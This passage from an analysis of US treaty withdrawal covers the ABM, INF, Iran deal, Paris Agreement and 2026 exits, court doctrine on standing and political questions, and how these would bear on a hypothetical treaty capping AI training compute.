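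The next major test came when President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty. On 6 June 2002, Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a House resolution urging the president to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against that ruling. Kucinich and 31 other House members sued on 11 June, two days before the withdrawal took effect.

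Judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on 30 December 2002 on two independent grounds. The first was that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a concrete injury that a court can remedy. They said that Bush had deprived them of a vote on the withdrawal, but conceded that every other member of Congress had suffered the same loss. Neither the House nor Congress had authorised them to sue. Bates also noted that they had other ways to put pressure on the president, such as refusing money for missile defences, passing a law against deploying them, rejecting nominees and, as a last resort, impeachment.

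Bates's second ground was the political question doctrine. He acknowledged that no single rationale in *Goldwater* controlled, but he found Rehnquist's opinion "instructive and compelling". He added that Russia might already have acted on the American notice, and that a ruling against the president more than a year after the announcement would embarrass the country. His concern about delay gives future plaintiffs a strong reason to sue early.

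*Kucinich* is a limited precedent. Congress had not objected as a body, so the case would also have failed under Powell's approach. Bates wrote that he was applying the political question factors to "this specific case". The plaintiffs decided not to appeal, according to the Arms Control Association (2003), so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Bates found only one other decision since *Goldwater* that treated Congress's role in ending a treaty as a political question. In that case, *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1986), a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to decide a challenge to the end of a friendship treaty with Nicaragua, and the appeals court affirmed on other grounds.

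### When Congress has passed a law

In 2012 the Supreme Court made it harder for courts to dismiss a claim based on a statute under the political question doctrine. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to comply because it took no position on which country had sovereignty over the city. Menachem Zivotofsky, who was born there, sued through his parents, and the lower courts held that the dispute was a political question.

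In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed lower courts that had assumed they would have to settle American policy on Jerusalem. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and only one of the nine justices dissented. The lower courts only had to decide whether Congress's law was constitutional, which the Supreme Court called "a familiar judicial exercise". Judges could strike down a statute if it unlawfully intruded on the president's powers, and otherwise enforce it.

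In its work on NATO, the Congressional Research Service suggests that this reasoning may make courts less likely to dismiss a case against a president who left a treaty in defiance of a statute. Rehnquist had found no standard for deciding how a treaty should end, but a statute would give judges a text to apply. They could decide whether the statute was valid by looking at the Constitution's wording, its structure and the historical record. Government lawyers could still cite Rehnquist, particularly if the treaty contained a promise to fight for an ally, although his opinion lacked the majority that Roberts's had.

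Taheran argues that the Supreme Court should hear such a case, because a president who defies a statute has created the kind of impasse Powell described. Congress could still lose. When Zivotofsky's case returned to the Court in 2015, the justices struck down the passport law because it interfered with the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign states.

The passport law gave Zivotofsky a personal right, so he was plainly entitled to sue. Opponents of a treaty exit may not be able to, because a law that only forbids the president to leave a treaty might not give anyone such a right.

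### Who can sue?

To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must show an injury that affects them in particular, that the defendant's unlawful act caused it, and that a ruling could remedy it. For members of Congress, the leading case is *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). A few members voted against a law that let the president cancel individual spending items, then sued, arguing that the law reduced their power as legislators. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the loss fell on Congress as an institution and on all its members equally. If one of them retired, the claim would pass to that member's successor.

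The justices distinguished two earlier cases. In one, the House had refused to seat an elected member, who had therefore lost something personal. In the other, *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), twenty Kansas state senators had cast enough votes to block a constitutional amendment, but the state's lieutenant governor nullified those votes by breaking the tie against them.

Since *Raines*, the D.C. Circuit has applied the rule strictly. In 2000 it held that 31 members of Congress could not sue over President Clinton's use of force in Yugoslavia, which they said violated the War Powers Resolution, a statute limiting military action without congressional approval. So even if a law clearly barred the president from leaving a treaty, individual members probably could not sue to enforce it.

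A large group of senators might have a slightly stronger claim to standing. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit accepted the senators' standing in *Goldwater* because they claimed a right to block the exit with one-third of the Senate plus one, a power that a minority doesn't have over ordinary legislation. *Raines* has since undercut much of that reasoning. Thirty-four senators suing together could still compare themselves with the Kansas senators, since 34 votes are always enough to defeat a two-thirds majority. But the Kansas senators sued over the nullification of votes they had cast, and if a president withdraws without going to the Senate, its members will not have voted.

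A suit authorised by a whole chamber has better prospects than one brought by individual members. In *Raines* the Supreme Court attached "some importance" to the fact that neither house had authorised the plaintiffs. In 2015 it allowed Arizona's legislature to sue over the loss of its power to draw congressional districts, reasoning that the change would nullify any vote the legislature took on the subject. The Court expressly left open whether Congress could sue a president.

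The Congressional Research Service applies this reasoning to Section 1250A, the 2023 law against leaving NATO without congressional approval. A president who withdrew anyway would arguably nullify the vote that the law reserves to the Senate or Congress. An early Senate version included a procedure for authorising a lawsuit, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final text. Either chamber could presumably still vote to sue, though its majority might belong to the president's party.

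Private parties can sue only over their own losses. A citizen who objects that the president is breaking the law has what courts call a generalised grievance, which is not enough to sue. A company or individual with rights under a related statute has a better claim. The Congressional Research Service gives examples from NATO, including special visas for alliance staff and simpler export and purchasing rules for member countries. A withdrawal wouldn't repeal those statutes, but it could leave the people who rely on them uncertain of their rights. A private plaintiff would also avoid Rehnquist's argument that Congress can protect its own interests.

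### A lawsuit over an abandoned AI treaty

Suppose the Senate had consented to a treaty limiting the training of the most powerful AI systems, Congress had forbidden the president to leave it without approval, and a president gave notice of withdrawal anyway. A court would have less reason than in *Kucinich* to dismiss the case as a political question. Congress would have taken the formal action Powell required, and judges would be reviewing a statute, as in *Zivotofsky*. Rehnquist's point about military commitments would not apply unless the treaty also obliged its members to defend one another.

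Finding a plaintiff would be harder. AI developers would be the private parties most directly affected, but many would gain if the exit lifted limits on their work. People who feared danger from uncontrolled training would share that risk with everyone else, so a court could treat their complaint as a generalised grievance. A chip exporter might have a stronger claim if a statute made it easier to get licences for sales to treaty members and the exit put those licences in doubt. The best plaintiff would probably be a chamber of Congress that had voted to sue.

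A chamber of Congress that sued to stop a withdrawal would have to act fast. *Goldwater* took almost a year from the first filing to the Supreme Court's order, barely within the Taiwan treaty's one-year notice period. With three months' notice, the chamber would need an emergency order suspending the withdrawal while the case continued. The plaintiffs in *Kucinich* never asked for one. Once the withdrawal took effect, the government could argue that an American judge had no power to put the country back into the treaty, and so could not remedy the injury.

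The president's position would be much stronger if no statute governed withdrawal. Suits by individual members of Congress would almost certainly fail for lack of standing, as in *Kucinich*. The House or Senate could pass a resolution against the withdrawal and authorise a suit, which might satisfy Powell's condition. But that condition comes from one justice's opinion in 1979, and the judges would have no statute to enforce. If the commitment were only political, they would have no legal obligation to enforce either. If it were a binding treaty, the notice period would most likely run out before any judge ruled, as it did in 2002.

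## How did the United States leave the ABM Treaty?

The ABM Treaty, which Kucinich and his colleagues tried to save, had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. The Senate had consented to it by 88 votes to 2, and several influential senators still supported it in 2001. Senate support did not delay the withdrawal once President George W. Bush had decided on it. The United States left six months after he gave notice, the earliest the treaty allowed.

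### Why two rivals gave up defences

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to destroy nuclear warheads on their way to a target. Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could build a defence of its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned both countries from developing or testing ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and from transferring their defences to allies.

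The reasoning was that missile defences would feed the arms race. If one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more to get through. A side with defences might also be tempted to strike first, because it would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived its attack. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that limits on defences reduced the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles.

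Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, shows that less principled motives mattered too. Nixon and Kissinger had wanted a limited missile defence and also saw it as a bargaining chip. In August 1969 the vice president had to break a tied Senate vote to save its funding, and doubts in Congress about the technology and the arms race later made the full system unattainable. The CIA reported in 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back their defences around Moscow, probably because they realised that a determined attack could overwhelm them. Both governments were therefore giving up defences they already had reason to doubt. Ackerman's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) reports that the United States dismantled its only permitted site, in North Dakota, within a few months of deploying it.

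Opponents of the treaty deny that it restrained offensive weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought it had allowed a considerably larger Soviet arsenal, and an analyst who argued that Moscow could spend on missiles what it saved on defences. Both arsenals grew after 1972, but a companion agreement capped missile launchers and not warheads, so each side could put more warheads on each missile. It is also impossible to know how many warheads either side would have built to get past a working defence.

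### A clause that each side judged for itself

The treaty was of "unlimited duration", but its extraordinary-events clause let either party withdraw if it judged for itself that events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

On 9 May 1972, before the United States signed the treaty, the chief US negotiator declared that a failure to agree fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise US supreme interests and would be a basis for withdrawal. The Department of State (1972) repeated the declaration when it sent Nixon the treaty. Five years passed without such an agreement, and the United States stayed in. The treaty's withdrawal clause allowed a president to leave, but whether to use it was a political choice.

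Later presidents who found the treaty inconvenient first tried alternatives to withdrawal. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme for missile defences partly based in space, conflicted with the treaty's ban on space-based systems. His administration reinterpreted the treaty more permissively, and the Clinton administration restored the stricter reading. Clinton then asked Russia to modify the treaty so that the United States could build a limited national missile defence, and Russia refused (Woolf, *National Missile Defense*, 2001).

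### Bush's case, and the case against it

Bush's advisers said openly that their plans would break the treaty. They wanted interceptors in Alaska for emergency use, ship-based tests, and research on airborne and space-based lasers. For most of 2001 the administration tried to persuade Russia to leave the treaty jointly. President Vladimir Putin said he had been ready to modify it, but the Americans would discuss only how to end it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the administration had made a number of proposals, but he acknowledged spending "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw together, as Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*.

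Kellerhals reports in *U.S. Will Withdraw From 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the American ambassador gave Russia formal notice at 4:30 a.m. Washington time on 13 December 2001. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar notices because they had also signed memoranda about the treaty after the Soviet Union broke up. The extraordinary events given in the notice, which the Arms Control Association reprints, were the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and to armed groups, some of them evidently willing to attack the United States.

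In his *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), Bush argued that the treaty belonged to a hostile relationship that no longer existed. He said the danger now came from terrorists and "rogue states", and that he would not stay in a treaty that prevented effective defences against them. His deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, added that the treaty had stopped the United States from working on missile defence with its allies. The administration could also argue that a small system aimed at North Korea would not weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, so the original reason for the ban did not apply.

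Senators Carl Levin and Joseph Biden replied that the treaty did not yet block any test the country needed. They noted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat, and warned that missile defences could divert money from countering more likely threats and set off an arms race in Asia. Other critics said that leaving the treaty would not produce workable defences any sooner (Arms Control Association, *Arms Control Experts Fault U.S. Withdrawal From ABM Treaty*, 2002).

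Bush was right that the treaty restricted his plans for missile defence. Pentagon lawyers had already admitted that some planned tests would violate it, and the Alaskan site would have been legal only if built strictly for testing. It is less clear whether the defences were worth losing the treaty for, and their record since is mixed. The first Alaskan interceptors went into their silos in 2004, but the airborne laser, which Wolfowitz had presented as a possible major advance, never entered service.

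Biden also doubted that the threats met the treaty's test for leaving. Wachtel, in *Revisiting Goldwater v. Carter*, thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 met that test. The connection seems loose, since the hijackers used airliners and the treaty was about ballistic missiles, though the notice also cited foreign missile programmes. In any case, the decision was the United States' to make. In his response, included in Lavrov's *Letter dated 13 December 2001* (2001) to the UN Secretary-General, Putin called the withdrawal "mistaken" but accepted that the treaty gave each party the right to leave in exceptional circumstances. Biden called the issue a "nice legal argument" and was not sure it could stop the president.

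### Six months in Congress

Democrats controlled the Senate during the notice period, with Biden chairing the Foreign Relations Committee and Levin the Armed Services Committee, but the Senate never voted on whether to leave the treaty. The open challenges in Congress came in the last week of the notice period.

The House set aside Kucinich's resolution on 6 June 2002, after a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2002). Kucinich relied on an 1835 resolution in which the House had declared that a treaty with France "should be maintained". Henry Hyde, a Republican, answered that the Constitution gives the House no part in approving treaties, and that the Senate had accepted the withdrawal clause in 1972 along with the rest of the ABM Treaty.

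Four days later Senator Russ Feingold proposed *S. RES. 282* (2002), which disapproved of the withdrawal and declared that no treaty could end without the Senate's approval. He failed to get a vote on it, and it went to Biden's committee three days before the withdrawal took effect. Feingold warned that future administrations would judge from the Senate's inaction how seriously it took its role in ending treaties. The resolution would not have bound Bush, but if the Senate had passed it in January, the plaintiffs in *Kucinich* would have had the formal objection from a chamber of Congress that they lacked.

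The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, as Bush confirmed in his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002). On 15 June the head of the missile defence programme attended a groundbreaking ceremony for the Alaskan silos.

### What the exit caused, and what merely followed it

On 14 June Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia's 2000 law ratifying START II had already linked it to the ABM Treaty, and the Russian Foreign Ministry gave the American exit as one reason in its statement, in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002). The ministry also complained that the United States had not completed ratification, and the Senate had indeed never approved a 1997 protocol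 extending the treaty's deadlines. The American exit therefore ended an agreement that had never entered into force and was already in serious trouble.

The arms race that critics feared did not start immediately. On 24 May 2002, during the notice period, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each country to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Wolfowitz cited the treaty as evidence that leaving the ABM Treaty would not cause an arms race with Russia. The Moscow Treaty is weak evidence that the exit helped, because Bush had already promised cuts to that level in November 2001 and Putin wanted a range of 1,500 to 2,200. It was also easier to leave than the ABM Treaty, since either side could withdraw on three months' notice without citing an extraordinary event.

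On 1 March 2018, Putin presented a group of new strategic weapons, including a heavy missile, a manoeuvring hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He called them Russia's answer to the American withdrawal and the missile defences that followed. This explanation is plausible, since several of the weapons are designed to get around missile defences, and the withdrawal had removed any legal limit on the size of those defences. However, the United States then had only 44 long-range interceptors on its own soil, far too few to stop a Russian attack, and Putin had said in 2001 that Russia could already overcome missile defences. Work on the glider had begun in Soviet times, and Putin was speaking two weeks before an election. The withdrawal probably strengthened the case for these weapons in Moscow, but Russia may have built them anyway.

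### The INF Treaty

In 2019 the United States left another Cold War arms treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, on different grounds. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a prohibited cruise missile, and NATO's members backed the accusation in December 2018. Russia denied it, saying the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

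In early February 2019, the Trump administration gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It used a withdrawal clause almost identical to the ABM Treaty's and cited Russia's violation as the extraordinary event. Trump had also complained that China, which was not a party, could freely build the missiles the treaty banned. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

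When the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, it also suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's material breach. Bush had no such argument when he withdrew from the ABM Treaty. In March 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would start making components for new missiles. A notice period offers less protection if the departing government says the treaty has already been broken, because that government may stop complying before the period ends.

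The Senate had consented to the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, but its consent did not slow the exit, just as it had not slowed the ABM exit in 2002. In both cases the president decided alone, and the withdrawal clause set the date. Senate consent may still have made the decision itself harder to reach. A supporter of Bush's exit, writing in The Washington Times (2012), considered it "extremely difficult" to withdraw from ratified agreements even when they contain such a clause. Two long delays partly support his view. The ABM Treaty survived nearly two decades after Reagan announced his missile defence programme, and almost five years passed between the public accusation against Russia and the notice under the INF Treaty.

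### How far a limit on AI would be similar

Finke outlines an agreement that would cap the computing power used to train an AI system and let members leave in extraordinary circumstances. Like the ABM Treaty, it would restrict technology that nobody has built yet. The 1972 negotiators defined a missile defence by its purpose so that the limits would cover new inventions as well as interceptors and radars. They also agreed to discuss specific limits if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared. Reagan's lawyers still disputed how the treaty applied to space weapons. A computing cap would be easier to define, but Finke expects AI to keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. Members could then disagree about whether the cap still served its purpose, and a president who wanted to leave could cite the improvements as an extraordinary event.

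An AI cap would also be vulnerable to countries outside it. Bush justified leaving the ABM Treaty mainly by third parties' actions rather than Russia's. Finke's main scenario for a withdrawal also involves a non-member, one that was far behind but acquires enough chips to train a system at the limit.

A country could break out of an AI cap much faster, though. The United States needed about two years after leaving the ABM Treaty to install its first interceptors, and Russia could watch the work by satellite. A country leaving an AI agreement might already own the chips and data centres it needed, and could start a larger training run the day its notice expired. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is computing.

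Demand for AI is also greater than demand for missile defences was. In 1972 Congress was reluctant to fund missile defences, and no company was selling them to the public. AI developers would lose revenue as soon as a binding cap took effect, so pressure on a president to withdraw would start much earlier than it did under Bush's predecessors.

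## Why were the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement so easy to leave?

President Obama made the Iran nuclear deal and joined the Paris Agreement without asking for the Senate's consent, because he had no prospect of getting it. President Trump left both on his own authority. Senate consent might not have stopped him. In 2026 he also gave notice, again without asking Congress, to leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992.

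### Why the Iran deal was only a political commitment

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 14 July 2015, negotiated with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. Uranium at that level can fuel a power station, but weapons normally use uranium enriched to roughly 90%. For ten years Iran would keep only about a third of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that Iran kept to these limits.

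Nobody signed the Iran deal, and its text describes its contents as "voluntary measures". In November 2015 the State Department told a member of Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that its success would depend on inspections and the threat of renewed sanctions, not on legal force. This was a reasonable account of how to hold Iran to its promises, since inspectors could report a violation whether or not it broke a treaty. But the United States faced no similar threat if it stopped complying.

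Domestic politics probably mattered more. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in July 2015 that the administration had not made the Iran deal a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". He was right about the Iran deal, which only 42 senators supported when it came before the Senate that September, 25 fewer than a treaty would have needed with all 100 senators voting. Obama had to choose between a deal that his successor could drop and no deal. His critics answered that a promise with so little support in Congress should not bind the next president.

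### The Review Act and the senators' letter

Congress insisted on reviewing the Iran deal. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed 98 to 1 and Obama signed in May 2015, required him to send Congress the text of any nuclear agreement with Iran, whatever its legal form. He could not relax statutory sanctions during the review period, which was 60 days for a deal submitted in July. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval, he would lose the power to waive those sanctions, and the United States could not meet its commitments under the deal.

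Obama could veto such a resolution, however, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override him. Under the act, the support of 34 senators was therefore enough to save the deal, the same number that can block a treaty. The resolution never reached Obama because the deal's opponents had only 58 of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on it, and the review period ran out on 17 September.

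The act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was justified. Without certification, Congress could restore the sanctions through a fast-track procedure. Trump refused to certify the deal in October 2017, and Congress let the 60 days for fast-track action pass. Although the act gave Congress several ways to end American participation, it did not let Congress keep a president in the deal.

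On 9 March 2015, before the Iran deal was concluded, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders, organised by Senator Tom Cotton. They warned that they would regard any deal Congress had not approved as a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking such a deal would violate international law.

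Both sides argued as if the deal would be a binding agreement, but it turned out not to be. An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, and the deal did not, so the senators had, if anything, understated how easily a president could leave. Many Democrats accused them of sabotaging the negotiations, but the letter's forecast was correct.

### The exit of 2018 and the return of sanctions

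Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the Iran deal. The deal had no withdrawal clause and therefore no notice period. He objected that its limits would expire too soon and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits, and Britain, France and Germany urged him to stay.

He did not need to change any law, because Congress had never repealed its sanctions on Iran. The deal had depended on presidents renewing waivers every few months, and the next set was due that same week. The sanctions came back in two stages, in August and November 2018. The administration chose this delay, which gave companies time to wind up their business.

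Iran sued the United States under their 1955 friendship treaty, and in October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods and aircraft safety from the sanctions. The administration announced the same day that it would leave that treaty too, which required one year's notice.

The other participants stayed in the Iran deal after the United States left, but American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Most large ones stopped doing business there, so Iran lost much of what it had bargained for.

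Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year after the US withdrew. The deal recorded Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop complying, and in July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on its enriched uranium stockpile and the 3.67% limit on enrichment. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60% uranium, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further.

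The American exit was only one cause of Iran's move to higher enrichment. Iran raised its uranium enrichment to 20% after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and to 60% within days of sabotage at its main enrichment plant, when President Biden was already negotiating a return to the deal. Still, Iran broke the enrichment limits only after the sanctions had come back. In the failed talks with Biden, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and the Americans answered that no president could give one.

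### The part of the deal that had legal force

One part of the arrangement was binding. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted on 20 July 2015, set out how UN sanctions would end and how they could return. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Diplomats called this mechanism "snapback".

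In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the snapback provision in Security Council Resolution 2231. Its lawyers argued that the United States could still use the provision because the resolution listed it as a participant in the deal, even though Trump had announced in 2018 that the country was leaving. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government ignored the declaration, and Biden withdrew the claim the following year.

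Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, successfully used the snapback power in 2025, after the United States had tried and failed. They gave notice on 28 August, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the power was due to expire. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. By leaving the deal in 2018, the United States had put in doubt its right to use snapback, the strongest enforcement tool it had negotiated.

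By then the dispute had led to war. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. A second war followed in 2026, and in June the US and Iran agreed on a memorandum of understanding to end it. According to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them. Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that Iran would dilute the uranium on its own territory under IAEA supervision, and that the two sides had 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement.

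Iran and the United States still had no agreement in November. Talks had stalled over Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), and RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran refused to send the material abroad under any deal. Even if the talks succeed, a later president could stop sanctions relief granted by waiver, as happened with the relief Obama offered in 2015.

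### How the Paris Agreement avoided the Senate

The Paris Agreement, unlike the Iran deal, is binding under international law, so Obama needed some domestic authority to join it. The Senate had twice signalled that it would be hard to persuade. When its Foreign Relations Committee recommended the climate convention in 1992, it wrote that any later agreement on emissions targets and timetables would also need the Senate's consent. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also committing developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol of that year bound only rich countries, and no president sent it to the Senate.

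The Paris negotiators therefore made the procedure binding but not the targets. Each country must submit a new emissions plan every five years and report on its progress, but it chooses its own target and is not obliged to meet it. On the last day of the conference, American officials noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide cuts, and they insisted on changing it to "should". The United States' duty to help poorer countries financially continued one it already had under the 1992 convention.

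That text let the administration say that the agreement contained no binding targets and that existing law, chiefly the Clean Air Act, was enough to carry it out. The United States had already insisted that the 1992 convention's goal for emissions in 2000 be non-binding, according to Sue Biniaz, a former deputy US climate envoy, and Jean Galbraith in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

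Scholars disagree about how to classify the Paris Agreement in American law. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, call it a sole executive agreement, which a president may leave without Congress. David Victor, a political scientist quoted in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*, also sees no constitutional doubt about the exit. Harold Koh, in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, denies that Paris is a sole executive agreement, and Galbraith leaves the question open.

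The classification would matter if a court adopted Koh's mirror principle, but no court has done so, and the dispute did not delay either exit.

### Joining and leaving the Paris Agreement twice

Harvard Law School dates the American return to 19 February 2021, and the United Nations notice fixes the dates of the second exit.

| Step | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The United States signs | 22 April 2016 | Not yet a party |
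| Obama formally accepts the agreement | 3 September 2016 | Party from 4 November 2016 |
| Trump announces the first exit | 1 June 2017 | None abroad |
| First notice of withdrawal | 4 November 2019 | Out on 4 November 2020 |
| Biden applies to rejoin | 20 January 2021 | Party from 19 February 2021 |
| Trump orders the second exit | 20 January 2025 | None abroad |
| Second notice of withdrawal | 27 January 2025 | Out on 27 January 2026 |

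The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election and lasted 107 days. The three-year wait before a country can give notice of withdrawal delayed that exit only because Obama had joined at the end of his presidency, so the wait fell on his successor. If a president rejoined in early 2029, the wait would be over before a successor took office in January 2033, and the successor could give notice at once.

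Trump could also have avoided the wait by leaving the 1992 convention. A country that leaves the convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too, and by 2017 the convention required only one year's notice, so he could have been out of both by the summer of 2018. His first administration chose to stay in the convention, and Biniaz and Galbraith say it took a constructive part in the meetings.

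### The withdrawals of January 2026

In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every treaty the United States was party to and every intergovernmental organisation it belonged to and supported. The first results came on 7 January 2026 in a presidential memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). It lists 66 bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations.

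The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives the reason that these bodies no longer serve American interests. In a statement reported in The Record's *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, badly run or captured by people with agendas contrary to America's. He argued that they cost taxpayers money and achieved little, and that the United States would still cooperate where it benefited. The administration did not give separate reasons for each body.

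The legal change is smaller than the number 66 suggests. In *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Galbraith points out that most of the entries are not organisations, conventions or treaties. Many are informal forums, or offices within the UN that have no separate membership to give up. For the UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The United States still owes its regular UN dues, and in her view it may not choose which offices those dues fund.

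The memorandum was an instruction to government departments and did not itself end any membership. How long each exit takes depends on the body's rules. According to Sierra Club's *What's Next for Global Climate Action After Trump's Treaty Pullout?*, some bodies require up to three years' notice and a few have no rules on leaving.

Three of the bodies work on cybersecurity or freedom online. A former president of one of them describes all three in Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*:

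- The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of 42 governments that opposes internet censorship and shutdowns.
- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries build up their defences against cyberattacks.
- The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats trains governments to deal with disinformation, election interference and cyberattacks.

The list also includes the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, founded to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work, and the Venice Commission, a European legal advisory body that has pressed for stricter rules on spyware.

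No body on the list deals mainly with AI, but the Freedom Online Coalition came closest. *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* (Linzer and Bhatia, 2026) reports that it had been drafting AI governance guidelines, and AI safeguards were among the American priorities when the United States chaired it in 2023. To leave, the United States only had to send the group's Swiss chair a letter, which the coalition dates to 10 February 2026.

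The administration did not withdraw from some more important technology bodies. The Record notes that the memorandum does not mention the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications) or the UN working group on the security of information technology. The United States may still leave them, since the review continues. In September 2026 it also left a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before, and it was considering further exits, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

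### Leaving the climate convention

The convention is the hardest case on the list because it is an Article II treaty. At first it was unclear whether the administration meant to leave it formally or just stop attending, since the memorandum listed it among the UN bodies. The United Nations settled the question when it recorded the formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026. The exit takes effect a year after that date, and no other country has ever left the convention.

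In practice, the United States had stopped taking part before it gave notice. Biniaz and Galbraith report that in 2025, while still a full party, it failed to submit a mandatory emissions report. It also sent no delegation to the annual climate conference that year or the next (Gelles and Friedman, 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*). A notice period keeps a country legally bound but doesn't make its government comply.

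The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, argued in January 2026 that leaving the convention required the Senate's approval, and said it was considering a lawsuit. No direct challenge appears to have followed. Anyone who sued would struggle to show standing. Koh, however, argued in 2018 that states could challenge an exit from the Paris Agreement, because the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue in 2007 over global warming's damage to its coastline.

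That argument is weaker for the convention. According to *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), the convention contains no specific duty to cut emissions, so a state would find it hard to link particular damage to the exit. Koh told Schonhardt that individuals face the further difficulty that climate change harms everybody. Curtis Bradley expected the courts to call the issue a political question or rule for Trump even if someone had standing.

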